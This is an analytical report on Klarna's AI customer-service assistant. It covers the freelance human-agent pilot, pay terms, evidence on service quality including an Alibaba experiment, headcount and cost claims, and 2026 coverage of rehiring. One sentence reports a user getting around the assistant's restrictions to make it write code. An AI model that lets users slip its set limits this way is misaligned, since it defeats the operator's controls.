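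This doesn't quite match the statement to Ivanova three weeks earlier, which ruled out new hires except freelance agents. Klarna may have been filling some of these jobs from within. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*, reports that employees whose roles disappeared went "on the bench" and that 80% of them found another position at Klarna within days. Its workforce was not growing. Siemiatkowski said in the same interview that the company was losing 10 to 15 people a week, or 520 to 780 a year, which fits the 20% attrition rate he gave.

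### The pilot

Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the new agents would work "in an Uber type of setup", logging in remotely when they wanted to. Two were working at the time. He hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers, and eventually to replace "the few thousand human agents" that Klarna outsourced. Nordstrom described the recruits as "highly educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs" who would also give Klarna feedback on its products.

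Ivanova gave the starting pay as 400 Swedish kronor, or $41.17, but did not say what period it covered. It was an hourly rate, according to Klarna's *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* (2025), an advertisement from 13 March. Klarna kept advertising the role after the pilot began and changed the terms.

| Advertisement | Pay | Who could apply | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February 2025 | No figure; bonuses possible | Native Swedish speakers | Chosen by the agent |
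| 13 March 2025 | 400 kronor an hour, up to 1,000 with bonuses | Native Swedish speakers: experienced agents, other professionals, and students from their second year | Chosen by the agent |
| 3 October 2025 | As in March | Fluent Swedish speakers in six regions | Chosen by the agent |
| 2026 | From 400 kronor an hour before VAT; bonus scheme "in the works" | Residents of Sweden fluent in at least one of 12 languages | About 100 a month expected |

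The six regions in Klarna's October 2025 advertisement are Dalarna and the five counties to its north, the most thinly populated part of Sweden. Klarna gave no reason for the restriction, but it fits Siemiatkowski's interest in rural recruits.

The language requirement shows how far the pilot was from its goal. Native Swedish speakers can replace the agents who serve Swedish customers, but Klarna operates in 26 countries. Klarna's 2026 advertisement opened the role to speakers of German, French, Polish and other languages, though they still had to live in Sweden. Klarna would also need about 3,200 freelancers working 100 hours a month to replace the 2,000 or so outsourced agents it still needed in 2024, assuming those agents each worked 160 hours a month.

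### Pay and working conditions

The new agents were freelancers from the beginning, although Bloomberg's reporter called them "employees" and both heise online and CX Today described the plan as insourcing. By October 2025 Klarna required them to have *F-skatt*, the Swedish tax status for the self-employed, or to be willing to get it. They work directly for Klarna, but because it isn't their employer, it could recruit them and keep its hiring freeze.

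The freelance rate of 400 kronor an hour is less generous than it looks, because self-employed people cover their own social contributions. Swedish employers pay about 31% on top of wages for these, so a freelancer on 400 kronor costs Klarna about the same as an employee on 305 kronor, before holiday pay. Bonuses could have made a large difference, since the March advertisement put the possible total at 1,000 kronor an hour, but Klarna didn't say what an agent had to do to earn them. The 2026 version omits the 1,000-kronor figure, and the bonus scheme is only a plan.

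CX Today warned that Uber's drivers, as independent contractors, often go without healthcare, sick pay and a guaranteed minimum wage. Healthcare is less of a concern in Sweden, where it doesn't depend on having an employer, and Klarna's agents have a fixed hourly rate. Sick pay is a bigger concern, because none of the advertisements offers it. They don't offer paid holiday or a guaranteed number of hours either. Agents also have to supply their own computer, headset and internet connection, and from October 2025 a physical security key for logging in.

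Agents also now have less freedom to choose their hours. In 2026 Klarna still advertised "100% Flexibility", but it generally expected agents to be available for about 100 hours a month and to complete at least 60 hours of onboarding in the first two or three weeks. It added that those who worked 25 hours a week or more tended to perform best. For a student, these hours amount to a substantial part-time job, which makes the comparison with Uber less apt. Klarna had good reason to ask for them, because someone who works only a few hours a month will struggle to learn the rules on refunds and disputes.

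The pilot probably didn't save Klarna money on each agent, although CX Today suggested that finance might be part of the motive because work is often cheaper to do in-house. A freelancer working 160 hours a month at the base rate would cost about $79,000 a year, while Klarna's launch figures for the assistant imply about $57,000 per agent equivalent. The comparison is rough, because Swedish-speaking agents may always have cost more than average and the $57,000 may be too high. It still suggests that Klarna was willing to pay more for better human support, as Siemiatkowski said, at least for a very small group.

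The existing outsourced agents had little to gain from the pilot. Fortune (2025) reported that the assistant had taken over work from agents at Teleperformance, the French contractor whose shares fell in 2024. If the pilot succeeded, the remaining contract agents would lose their Klarna work too. Few of them could have applied for the new role in 2025, when it was open only to Swedish speakers living in Sweden.

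### Human service as a "VIP thing"

Siemiatkowski gave the plan a different emphasis at the SXSW festival in London on 4 June. *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that he told the audience service from a real person was "always going to be a VIP thing". He compared it to hand-stitched clothes, which people pay more for than machine-made ones. He said AI would take over boring manual work and Klarna would still promise its customers "a human connection".

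A VIP service is normally for a select few, but a month earlier Siemiatkowski had promised a human to any customer who wanted one. The comparison with clothes also leaves unclear who would pay. Edgecliffe-Johnson wrote nine days after the talk that customers "may pay a premium" to reach a real person, but this is again a journalist's paraphrase. In the remarks quoted from the talk and the interview, Siemiatkowski doesn't say that Klarna would charge.

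ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement* called the prospect a "two-tier nightmare", while acknowledging that Siemiatkowski hadn't given any details. It cites a 2022 conversation with Bernhard Schaffrik, a Forrester analyst, who described how such a system might give buyers of the cheap product only a chatbot and those who pay more a person. ITPro doubted that anyone would pay to speak to someone about a refund for a product they had already bought. The objection is especially strong for Klarna, because many of its customers contact it about a bill they think is wrong.

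Siemiatkowski was clearer in February 2026. In remarks quoted by Customer Experience Dive, he said AI would be "the cheap customer service" that everyone gets. He still called human contact the VIP experience of the future, but said Klarna should offer it to everyone who wants it. By that account, "VIP" refers to the intended quality of the service, and a customer with a disputed bill wouldn't have to pay extra to talk to a person.

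## Did the AI assistant make Klarna's service worse?

The public evidence does not show whether Klarna's service got worse overall after the AI assistant took over most of its chats. Klarna has mostly published averages, which can hold steady while customers with difficult problems do worse. The best evidence on how that happens comes from an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba.

### Four measures of quality

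Companies usually judge customer service by some mix of four numbers, and each of them can improve when the service has not.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction score | The average rating, or the share of satisfied customers, in a survey after the chat | The views of everyone who skips the survey, and how hard the cases were |
| Repeat-contact rate | The share of customers who come back about the same problem | Customers who give up, or who complain somewhere else |
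| Time to resolution | The time from the start of a case to its end | Chats that end without solving the problem |
| Share closed without a handover | Cases the AI finishes with no human agent | Customers who leave because they cannot reach a person |

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Customers rated only 17% of the chats, and 43% of the chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. Klarna announced a 25% fall in repeat inquiries but didn't give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 3%, which would matter much less.

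The last measure is the easiest to misread. Klarna's assistant handles two thirds of its customer service chats, but it may hand some of them to human agents, so the share it closes alone may be smaller. A company can also raise this number by making its human agents harder to find.

### How the AI can score higher and still be worse

Suppose that 90% of customers with easy cases are satisfied, whoever answers them. With hard cases, a human agent satisfies 60% and the AI only 40%. Then suppose that the AI gets mostly easy cases and the human agents mostly hard ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

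| | Easy cases satisfied | Hard cases satisfied | Share of easy cases | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 90% | 40% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Human agents | 90% | 60% | 20% | 66% |

The AI's overall score is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5, and the human score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66. The AI scores 21.5 points higher overall even though it is no better at easy cases and clearly worse at hard ones.

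This makes Klarna's claim of equal satisfaction less reassuring. If the AI in the example scored the same 66% as the human agents, it would satisfy about 67% of customers with easy cases, while a person would satisfy 90%. Klarna's mix of cases is unknown and probably less lopsided than in the example. But if its assistant had the easier cases and was as good as a person at each kind, it should have scored higher than the agents. Customers who dislike chatbots could also ask for a person at the start, which probably raised the assistant's score further.

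Siemiatkowski has described a similar split. March reported him as saying that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment, more efficiently than people do, but that customers with complex problems tend to be more satisfied with a skilled agent.

The overall effect can still be small. If the AI in the example takes two thirds of all chats, 70% of the company's cases are easy. Human agents alone would satisfy 81% of customers, and the AI and the agents together would satisfy 80.3%, a difference nobody would notice in a quarterly report. Klarna said in its results for the first quarter of 2025 that satisfaction had stayed steady after the launch, and Julie Geller of the research firm Info-Tech told Customer Experience Dive that this is normal when a company automates the right requests. But the assistant handled 1.3 million enquiries a month in 2025, and at that volume the example's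 invented rates would leave 13,000 more customers dissatisfied every month, all of them with hard cases.

### What outsiders found when they tried it

Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, spent 15 minutes in February 2024 trying to make the assistant invent an answer, and failed. That is a strength in a chatbot that deals with people's debts. Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot made up a refund policy. Klarna's assistant also switched to Hungarian when Orosz did, and its grammar was as good as a native speaker's. Another user got around its restrictions and had it write computer code.

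Orosz was less impressed by how much it could do. On X he called it "underwhelming", because it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him to a person. "It acts basically as a filter to get to customer support," he wrote, in a post that Ivanova quotes. He ran one short test with one purchase, which could not show how the assistant handled a real dispute.

A harsher review, Voiceflow's *Behind the hype*, lists six problems, from long-winded replies to answers that were "outrageously incorrect". Voiceflow sells tools for building chatbots and used the review to give advice on building better ones, so it had a reason to be hard on Klarna's. Even so, the review is a reason not to read too much into Orosz's 15 minutes without an error.

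### Complaints to regulators and consumer bodies

No known public complaint series shows that Klarna's service declined after the assistant's launch. The available figures come from four bodies. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service rules on disputes that customers could not settle with a financial firm. Norway's equivalent, Finansklagenemnda, counts how often it had to remind each firm to send a missing reply, in *Antall purringer per foretak* ("Number of reminders per company"). In the United States, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a private organisation, both collect complaints. Park's *Buy Now Pay Later(BNPL) regulatory gap*, a Georgetown University student paper, counts complaints to the CFPB about Klarna and its American rival Affirm.

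| Record | Period | Klarna | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK ombudsman cases | July 2025 to March 2026 | 427 | 146,603 for all firms |
| Norwegian reminders | 2024 | 91 | 44 for DNB, the next highest bank |
| CFPB complaints | January 2023 to April 2026 | 1,641 | 11,755 for Affirm |
| BBB complaints | Three years to July 2025 | 2,647 | 991 closed in the last 12 months |

Klarna reported 11 million UK customers in 2025, so the British cases come to about 4 for every 100,000 customers over nine months. That rate is low, but few people take a dispute as far as an ombudsman, and the figures do not separate poor service from disagreements over money. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 158,900 complaints about all firms in the first half of 2025, and its monthly average then fell by 38%, so a fall in Klarna's cases over the same period would not prove that its service had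 improved.

The least flattering figure comes from Norway, where Klarna needed more than twice as many reminders as DNB about its replies to the complaints board, Finansklagenemnda. The board warns that the firms differ in market share and number of cases. The chatbot presumably doesn't handle these replies, so if the reminders point to a weakness, it is more likely in Klarna's staffing or procedures.

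In the United States, complaints to the CFPB about Klarna and Affirm together rose from 3,047 in 2024 to 6,231 in 2025. Complaints about all companies also doubled, from about 3.2 million to 6.6 million, according to the CFPB. Affirm accounts for 88% of the complaints in Park's data, and more than half of the total concern credit reports and debt collection.

The BBB numbers come closest to showing a trend. They work out to about 830 complaints a year in the first two years and 991 in the third, a rise of roughly 20%. But Klarna's American business was growing at the time, and the first two years include several months with the assistant, so the rise is weak evidence of worse service.

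### A field experiment at Alibaba

In August 2024 Alibaba gave 302 of 647 customer service workers an AI system that could answer standard enquiries by itself. These workers supervised the AI and still handled other chats, while the remaining 345 worked without it. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works for Alibaba, analysed 680,676 chats. Because Alibaba assigned the workers at random and labelled the chats suitable for the AI in both groups, the researchers could compare the AI with people on the same kinds of case. Klarna's figures can't be used to make this comparison.

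Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the AI. In those chats, the average duration fell by about 15% and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts did not clearly change in the main analysis, which used daily data, but they rose significantly in an hourly analysis.

The AI finished 35% of its chats without help. In the others, a worker stepped in, or monitoring software called one in because the problem was too difficult or the customer was getting frustrated. The results depended heavily on which of these happened.

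| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software called a worker: problem too difficult | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called a worker: customer frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

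Each row compares the AI's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. (The paper gives the changes in duration as 64.6%, 9.5%, 19.1% and 40.8%, but these are differences in logarithms. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

When the AI finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated the chat much lower. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated. An assistant can solve as many problems as a person and still leave customers less happy, which is a reason to be careful with both of Klarna's main quality claims.

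Handing over a difficult problem took more time but did not lower the quality of service. Orosz had roughly this kind of handover at Klarna, where the assistant quickly passed him to a person. Handovers after the customer became frustrated went much worse. They came later in the chat, and the workers who took over sent about 9 messages instead of 10 and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as having already failed. Alibaba also paid the workers by the number of chats, which gave them little reason to spend longer on each one.

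The frustration result is less certain than the overall one. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one on 12 characteristics, but some customers who lost patience with the AI might have lost it with a person too, which may explain some of the 0.93-point drop.

Wang and colleagues review earlier research with a similar pattern. In an experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2026), AI help in online chats sometimes improved speed and customers' mood but worked poorly when the company had already let the customer down. A 2023 study of voice-based AI found fewer complaints in some cases, but customers asked for a person more often when the software misrecognized their speech.

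### The cases left to people

When AI takes the easy cases, the average case that reaches a human agent gets harder even if customers' problems stay the same. In the invented example, 70% of all cases are easy, but only 20% of the cases left to human agents are easy. Customer satisfaction with the human agents falls from 81% to 66%, even though none of them does a worse job. If an easy case takes 5 minutes and a hard one 20, their average time per case rises from 9.5 minutes to 17. A manager who keeps the old targets will conclude that the agents have become slower and worse at satisfying customers.

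Something similar happened at Konsumenternas Bank- och finansbyrå, a Swedish foundation that advises consumers on banking. It reported for 2025 that its simplest enquiries had fallen away as people got the answers to those from AI.

A Klarna case that reached the Financial Ombudsman Service is an example of the kind that remains, which an agent cannot settle with a passage from the help pages. Fraud had affected a customer's account, and Klarna believed the fraudsters had cloned her phone or SIM card to get round its security. She wanted £10,000 in compensation. Klarna sent a final response in May 2025 and another a week later, but she still took the case further. An investigator found that Klarna had escalated the matter quickly.

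Some customers also arrive annoyed after trying the AI. An agent who handles only these handovers no longer gets easy chats to break up the day. Wang and colleagues warn that these agents could become emotionally exhausted and lose touch with ordinary cases, although they might also learn to step in sooner.

### Bad AI or bad staffing

Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports her as saying that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not deal with more nuanced questions. The article does not give the number of complaints. Leggett considered simple, repetitive questions a perfect job for AI, and she blamed Klarna for focusing on costs and losing experienced staff.

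Siemiatkowski put more of the blame on the outsourced agents. If he was right, the assistant did not have to be very good to match their satisfaction scores. In the podcast interview that March reported on, he also admitted that Klarna had not been especially good at automated phone menus and help pages. Some of the assistant's early gains may have come from replacing poor self-service.

Alibaba's results partly support both sides. Weighting the rating change for each type of chat by that type's share of the AI's chats gives an overall drop of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 that Wang and colleagues measured. About two thirds of the calculated drop comes from chats the AI finished alone, so better handovers would not have prevented most of it. But repeat contacts clearly rose only when a worker took over a chat with a frustrated customer, and a company can reduce those contacts by having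 workers step in earlier.

Staffing also affected the chats the AI didn't handle. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats less often, and the chats' ratings rose by 0.09 points, enough to keep ratings across all chats from falling. Alibaba's workers could spend the time the AI saved on other customers, while much of Klarna's gain came from spending less on contractors. The comparison is limited because Alibaba's AI handled a far smaller share of chats than Klarna's.

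A company can also choose which customers bypass automation. The former Citibank engineer Orosz interviewed recalled that the bank's automated phone system annoyed customers, so the bank connected its most valuable ones directly to a person. Klarna let anyone ask for a human agent, which was fairer, but how much this helped depended on how good the agent was.

The staffing explanation fits Klarna somewhat better. Its assistant handed difficult questions to human agents early, at least when Orosz tried it, so the quality of service in those cases depended mostly on the agents. The assistant may still have made service worse if customers liked it less than a human agent, even when it solved their problem. Klarna could answer much of the question by publishing satisfaction scores and repeat-contact rates for each type of problem, separating the chats the assistant closed alone from those it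 handed over.

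## Mid-2025 to November 2026: more automation and a few more people

Klarna's AI assistant did more work after May 2025, and the company's own staff kept shrinking. Klarna also recruited some human agents, but in November 2026 it still called them a "small number".

### From 800 to 853 agent equivalents

On 18 November 2025, in Klarna's first earnings call as a listed company, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of about 853 full-time agents, up from about 700, with "a saving of 60 million" dollars (Klarna, 2025). He didn't say what period the saving covered. The figure of 853 is the latest known.

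| Date | Agent equivalents | Saving | Period of the saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 700 | $40 million (forecast) | 2024 |
| March 2025 | More than 800 | $39 million | 2024 |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | 800 | None given | None |

The figure in the last row is probably an old one, not a sign that the assistant was doing less. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) is about jobs and gives the figure as background. CX Dive (2025) overstated the assistant's growth by writing that it had been doing the work of 700 agents at the start of 2025. The figure had already passed 800 by March, so the rise to 853 was at most 7%, not 22%.

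Klarna's customer base grew faster than that, from 92 million active customers at the end of 2024 to 114 million in the autumn of 2025. The assistant did the work of about 8.7 agents per million customers at the start of that period and 7.5 at the end. The new customers may have needed less help, or Klarna may have prevented some enquiries by improving its app. But Siemiatkowski had said in May that the assistant was taking on harder cases, which should have raised the figure. These figures give little sign that the assistant was rapidly replacing the remaining human agents.

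The $60 million could be a total since the launch or an annual rate. CX Dive wrote that the assistant "has saved" that much, which sounds like a total. But Klarna had already claimed $39 million for 2024, so a total of $60 million would leave only $21 million for the first nine months of 2025. That would be about $28 million a year, less than in 2024, even though the assistant was doing more work.

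If the $60 million is an annual rate, it comes to about $70,000 per agent equivalent, compared with $57,000 at launch. A weaker dollar and higher contractor prices could explain some of this large increase. An annual rate seems more likely, partly because Siemiatkowski gave the figure together with a number of full-time jobs.

CX Dive also noted that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. This doesn't contradict the claimed saving if Klarna again measured it against a budget. In the next quarter, this spending rose to $51 million from $46 million a year earlier, according to Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Without exchange-rate changes, the increase was only 2%, while the value of customers' purchases grew by 23%.

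If spending had kept pace with purchases in dollar terms, it would have reached about $61 million, $10 million more than Klarna spent. Klarna can't credit all of that difference to the assistant, because the $51 million also covers other operations and a customer who buys more doesn't necessarily ask more questions. The figures are still decent evidence that Klarna was serving a larger business without spending much more on service.

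Kate Leggett, the Forrester analyst, suspected that Klarna had managed the "optics" of its savings for the stock market listing. That may explain some of the earlier publicity, but Klarna raised its claim to $60 million two months after the listing. It still had reason to impress shareholders, since its shares had lost about 59% by February 2026, according to Munis.

### Fewer employees and higher average pay

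The Guardian reported that Klarna had 2,907 employees in November 2025, down from 5,527 at the end of 2022. This matches the 47% fall that Siemiatkowski gave on the earnings call. By the end of December headcount was 2,795, and Klarna (2026) put the fall since 2022 at 49%. No exact headcount is known for any later date.

In 2025, Klarna lost 29% of its managers and 14% of its other employees. The number of employees aged 30 or under fell by 39%, compared with 13% for those aged 31 to 50. A hiring freeze tends to shrink the youngest group fastest, because few young people join and those already there get older. Engineers were exempt from the freeze and made up a growing share of the staff.

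Klarna's revenue per employee rose from $1.1 million in November 2025 to $1.24 million at the end of the year. Klarna seems to divide the last 12 months' revenue, about $3.5 billion for 2025, by the number of employees at the end of the period. Dividing by the average number of employees in 2025 gives a lower figure, about $1.16 million, because the average includes people who left during the year.

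Both versions leave out the outsourced agents, although Klarna needs them to run its business. Adding the roughly 2,000 that Siemiatkowski mentioned to CBS News in 2024 would reduce revenue per head to about $730,000.

Average pay rose as the staff shrank. The Guardian reported an increase from $126,000 in 2022 to $203,000 in November 2025, or 61%. Three months later, Munis reported an increase of nearly 50%, possibly because Siemiatkowski used a different starting date or left out some kinds of pay. Either figure is consistent with Klarna's earlier promise to share the gains from AI with its employees.

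Some of the increase probably came from changes in who worked there. If a team has an engineer earning $150,000 and a junior marketer earning $70,000, their average pay is $110,000. If the marketer leaves, the average rises to $150,000, even though the engineer's pay hasn't changed. Klarna's loss of younger staff and its growing share of engineers would both raise the average in this way. A weaker dollar also makes salaries paid in kronor and euros higher when converted to dollars.

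One very high earner can also raise the average. Klarna's highest-paid person received 467 times the median employee's pay in 2025. Across 2,795 employees, that would add about 17% of median pay to the average. Klarna may not have included this person in the average it gave investors, but if it did, that average is a poor guide to what a typical employee earns.

The pay rises offset much of Klarna's savings from having fewer staff. Multiplying headcount by average pay gives roughly $696 million for 2022 and $590 million for November 2025, a fall of 15%, while headcount fell by 47%. Siemiatkowski acknowledged on the call that the reduction in staff was not fully reflected in total staff costs.

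### Evidence on the outsourced agents

Klarna's headcount fell by 627 in 2025, but that count excludes outsourced agents and freelancers, so the number of people answering customers could have gone up or down. Klarna's spending is a slightly better guide. Excluding exchange-rate changes, customer service and operations cost almost the same at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, so Klarna was probably not buying far less human support, unless contractors' prices or other costs in the same category had risen sharply.

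The evidence that Klarna still used contractors is clearer. In the annual report that its board signed on 26 February 2026, Klarna wrote that it "has strategically chosen to outsource its customer service operations". Nine months earlier, Siemiatkowski had told Bloomberg that he eventually wanted to replace the outsourced agents. Klarna may have replaced a few of them by February, but outsourcing was still its normal arrangement.

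### Fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030

In February 2026 Siemiatkowski told the "20 VC" podcast that he expected Klarna to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without any layoffs. Employees stay for five years on average, he said, so about 20% leave each year. He explained that AI was improving quickly and that Klarna could build what it had planned with its existing staff.

This forecast leaves room for some hiring. If 20% of the staff left each year and Klarna hired nobody, 3,000 employees would become 1,920 after two years and about 1,230 after four. To fall just below 2,000 in four years, Klarna would need to shrink by only about 10% a year, so it could replace roughly half of the people who leave. Siemiatkowski may have been cautious, or he may expect the hiring freeze to loosen.

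He had already said in August 2024 that Klarna's staff could eventually fall to 2,000, but the company did not want to set a deadline then. By February 2026 it had a deadline, which was nearly four years away.

Siemiatkowski named one group of employees he thought AI could never replace, the people who work directly with retailers, such as staff in Portland who talk to Nike and staff in China who talk to Shein. He didn't include customer service agents, though at the time he was also promising that customers could always reach a person. These positions are compatible because the forecast doesn't cover outsourced agents.

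### The results of 17 November 2026

Klarna (2026) reported higher revenue and a smaller loss for the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of customers' purchases | $32.7 billion | $36.1 billion |
| Revenue | $903 million | $1,009 million |
| Transaction margin | $281 million | $371 million |
| Adjusted operating result | −$14 million | $21 million |
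| Net result | −$95 million | −$65 million |
| Active customers | 114 million | 122 million |

Transaction margin is Klarna's revenue minus the costs of payment processing, credit losses and borrowing the money it lends. It rose by $90 million, but the adjusted operating result improved by only $35 million because operating costs rose by $55 million. If Klarna still defines these terms as it did at the end of 2025, operating costs grew by about 19%, from $295 million to $350 million, while revenue grew by 12%.

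A year earlier, Siemiatkowski had told investors that AI had helped Klarna increase revenue by 108% while operating costs stayed flat. In the latest quarter, the improvement came mainly from lending. Klarna's provision for credit losses fell from 0.72% to 0.56% of purchases, which was worth about $58 million at the 2026 volume. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI produced further savings, although the assistant could have been saving money while Klarna spent more on other things.

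Growth had also slowed. In the second quarter, Klarna (2026) had reported a 27% rise in revenue and an adjusted operating result of $91 million. The nine financial highlights in the November release include neither headcount nor agent equivalents, so they don't extend either series.

Klarna's newer products may create more work for human agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reported that customers spent $4.5 billion on Klarna's card in the quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, although only 6% of customers used it. It also reported that Klarna's financing for larger purchases in the United States grew by 73%, and that early missed payments rose on these loans but fell on ordinary pay-later loans. A customer who can't repay a large loan or has found a fraudulent card payment needs more help than one who wants to check a due date. If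 these products keep growing, Klarna could need more skilled agents even if its chatbot improves.

### The 2026 shopping assistant

On the same day, Klarna announced a personal AI shopping assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage, which is easy to confuse with its customer service chatbot. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) called it "the Klarna AI-assistant". Klarna said it would find a product at the best price and buy it, and the customer would pay only once the product arrived. The company also promised help with returns and restaurant bookings.

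Klarna opened only a waiting list that day, so the product did not contribute to the 853 agent equivalents or the $60 million saving. It could later reduce customer service work, since a customer whose return it arranges properly may never need to ask Klarna about the bill. It could also create a new kind of dispute for Klarna to settle if Klarna's own software buys, for example, the wrong pair of shoes. Because the products have similar names, future figures for the "AI assistant" could be hard to interpret unless Klarna separates the two.

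### How many people Klarna recruited

The human pilot had started with two agents in May 2025. That autumn, some of Klarna's office staff also moved into customer support. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, relayed a Business Insider report based on accounts from three Klarna employees. They said people from marketing, engineering, legal, operations and analytics first heard that their roles were "no longer a priority". Klarna then put them in a pool for reassignment, and many went to customer service. Business Insider could not establish how many people moved.

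The account is second-hand and the employees were anonymous, but it is believable. Siemiatkowski had already described a "bench" for employees whose roles had disappeared, and said in May that Klarna was giving more employees time for difficult problems and complaints. Fisher presented the moves as part of a U-turn on AI, but they could equally have been a way to avoid layoffs, since Klarna had people without a role and wanted better support. These employees would have known the company better than most contractors' agents, though an engineer wouldn't necessarily know how to settle a refund dispute.

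On the November 2025 earnings call, Siemiatkowski said that hiring was not the right approach at that point, apart from small exceptions that would not affect total headcount.

If Klarna counted the pilot's freelancers as consultants, there were at most 354 of them at the end of 2025, the total number of consultants in its annual report. There were probably far fewer, because a company like Klarna also uses consultants for other work. It had 419 consultants a year earlier, but the average for 2025 was only 309, so the number must have fallen below 309 and then risen again during the year. Some of that rise may have been new customer service agents. If Klarna counted the freelancers as outside suppliers instead, the annual report sets no limit on their number.

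In November 2026, a Klarna spokesperson told Fortune that the company needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases". Klarna had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people to find out where the "human touch" was most valuable to customers. "Directly" probably means without a contractor in between, since Klarna's advertisements were for freelancers. Given its stated purpose, the hiring sounds more like a continuing trial than an effort to replace a few thousand outsourced agents.

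Even 100 freelancers, each working 100 hours a month, could do the work of only about 3% of the outsourced agents Klarna used in 2024. It would take about 245 of them to match the increase in the AI assistant's work between its launch and November 2025, which was equivalent to 153 agents.

Klarna has not said how many freelancers it has, how many hours they work or what share of cases they handle. It has not given a precise number of outsourced agents since 2024, and its accounts do not separate spending on contractors from spending on the AI assistant. Some outsourced agents may have lost their Klarna work to the new recruits, but there is no public data to confirm this.

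## October and November 2026: Klarna as the example of AI rebounding

Between 29 October and 9 November 2026, the Associated Press (AP), CNBC, International Business Times UK (IBTimes UK) and Fortune published articles about employers who replace workers with AI and then want people back. The AP, IBTimes UK and Fortune used Klarna and the carmaker Ford as examples. The admission that the AP and Fortune attributed to Siemiatkowski was about 18 months old by then, and its wording had changed.

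### Four articles in twelve days

*What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026), published by the AP on 29 October, has two sentences on Klarna. Bussewitz writes that the company "began recruiting" human customer service representatives again last year, and that Siemiatkowski had acknowledged to Bloomberg that Klarna's reliance on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. Both sentences are in the past tense, and "last year" is correct, but the article doesn't date the interview. Ford is the only other company it describes as changing course. Microsoft, Barclays and Kroger appear only as companies that have announced cuts.

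The headline and opening paragraphs are about companies that rehire workers they laid off. Before discussing Klarna, Bussewitz cites a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, whose respondents had hired people for "the same or similar work". Klarna fits this looser description better, but a reader could easily miss the change and assume that Klarna rehired people it had dismissed.

The AP article has at least two versions. One says reversals happen often enough to have "trend status". The other, which the Utah news site KSL ran under the same headline, gives only a nickname for them, the "AI boomerang". Both versions acknowledge that it is hard to know how common reversals are, and their sentences about Klarna are identical.

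CNBC Make It followed on 30 October with an article on AI rebounding. Fortune later linked to the article next to a count of job cuts that employers had blamed on AI, but did not use it as a source on Klarna.

On 1 November, IBTimes UK presented the rehiring as under way. Its headline said firms are "now having to rehire staff quickly", and its summary said Klarna and Ford "are rehiring workers". The subheading made a weaker claim, that Klarna had "restored customer-service hiring". IBTimes UK probably started from the AP's article, published three days earlier, since it used the same term and the same two companies, but nothing in the AP's account suggests that Klarna hired quickly.

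Fortune used SHL's term, "AI rebounding", and opened with SHL's survey of workers in the United States and Britain. It presented Klarna as one of several "prominent companies" that had already run into the limits of AI. It described Klarna's recruiting in the past tense without giving a date, so a reader could place it at any time up to November 2026. Fortune added a new reply from Klarna, which said it was directly hiring only a "small number" of people. Klarna's advertisements in 2026 were for agents living in Sweden, so SHL is unlikely to have surveyed any of them.

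In August, Stan covered the trend without using Klarna as an example, relying on Forrester's forecast and naming no company that had reversed its AI layoffs.

### From cost-cutting to automation

The AP and Fortune both credit the admission to Bloomberg, which published its interview with Siemiatkowski on 8 May 2025. However, Fortune links the word "began", about the recruiting, to Bloomberg's article, and "acknowledged", about the admission, to the AP. Fortune therefore seems to have paraphrased the AP, which had itself paraphrased a sentence by Bloomberg's reporter. The reporter did not quote Siemiatkowski saying that anything had gone too far.

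In September 2025, just before Klarna's stock market listing, Siemiatkowski spoke to Reuters for its article *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). In July 2026, the news site Forkast included Klarna in a short list of companies that had changed their minds about AI.

| Date | Outlet | What had gone too far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May 2025, first version | Bloomberg, reprinted by The Star | Siemiatkowski's pursuit of cost-cutting, fuelled by AI |
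| 8 May 2025, revised version | Bloomberg | His pursuit of cost-cutting in customer service, fuelled by AI |
| 10 September 2025 | Reuters | Using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and products (it "may have") |
| July 2026 | Forkast | AI customer service |
| 29 October 2026 | AP | Relying on an AI chatbot to cut costs |
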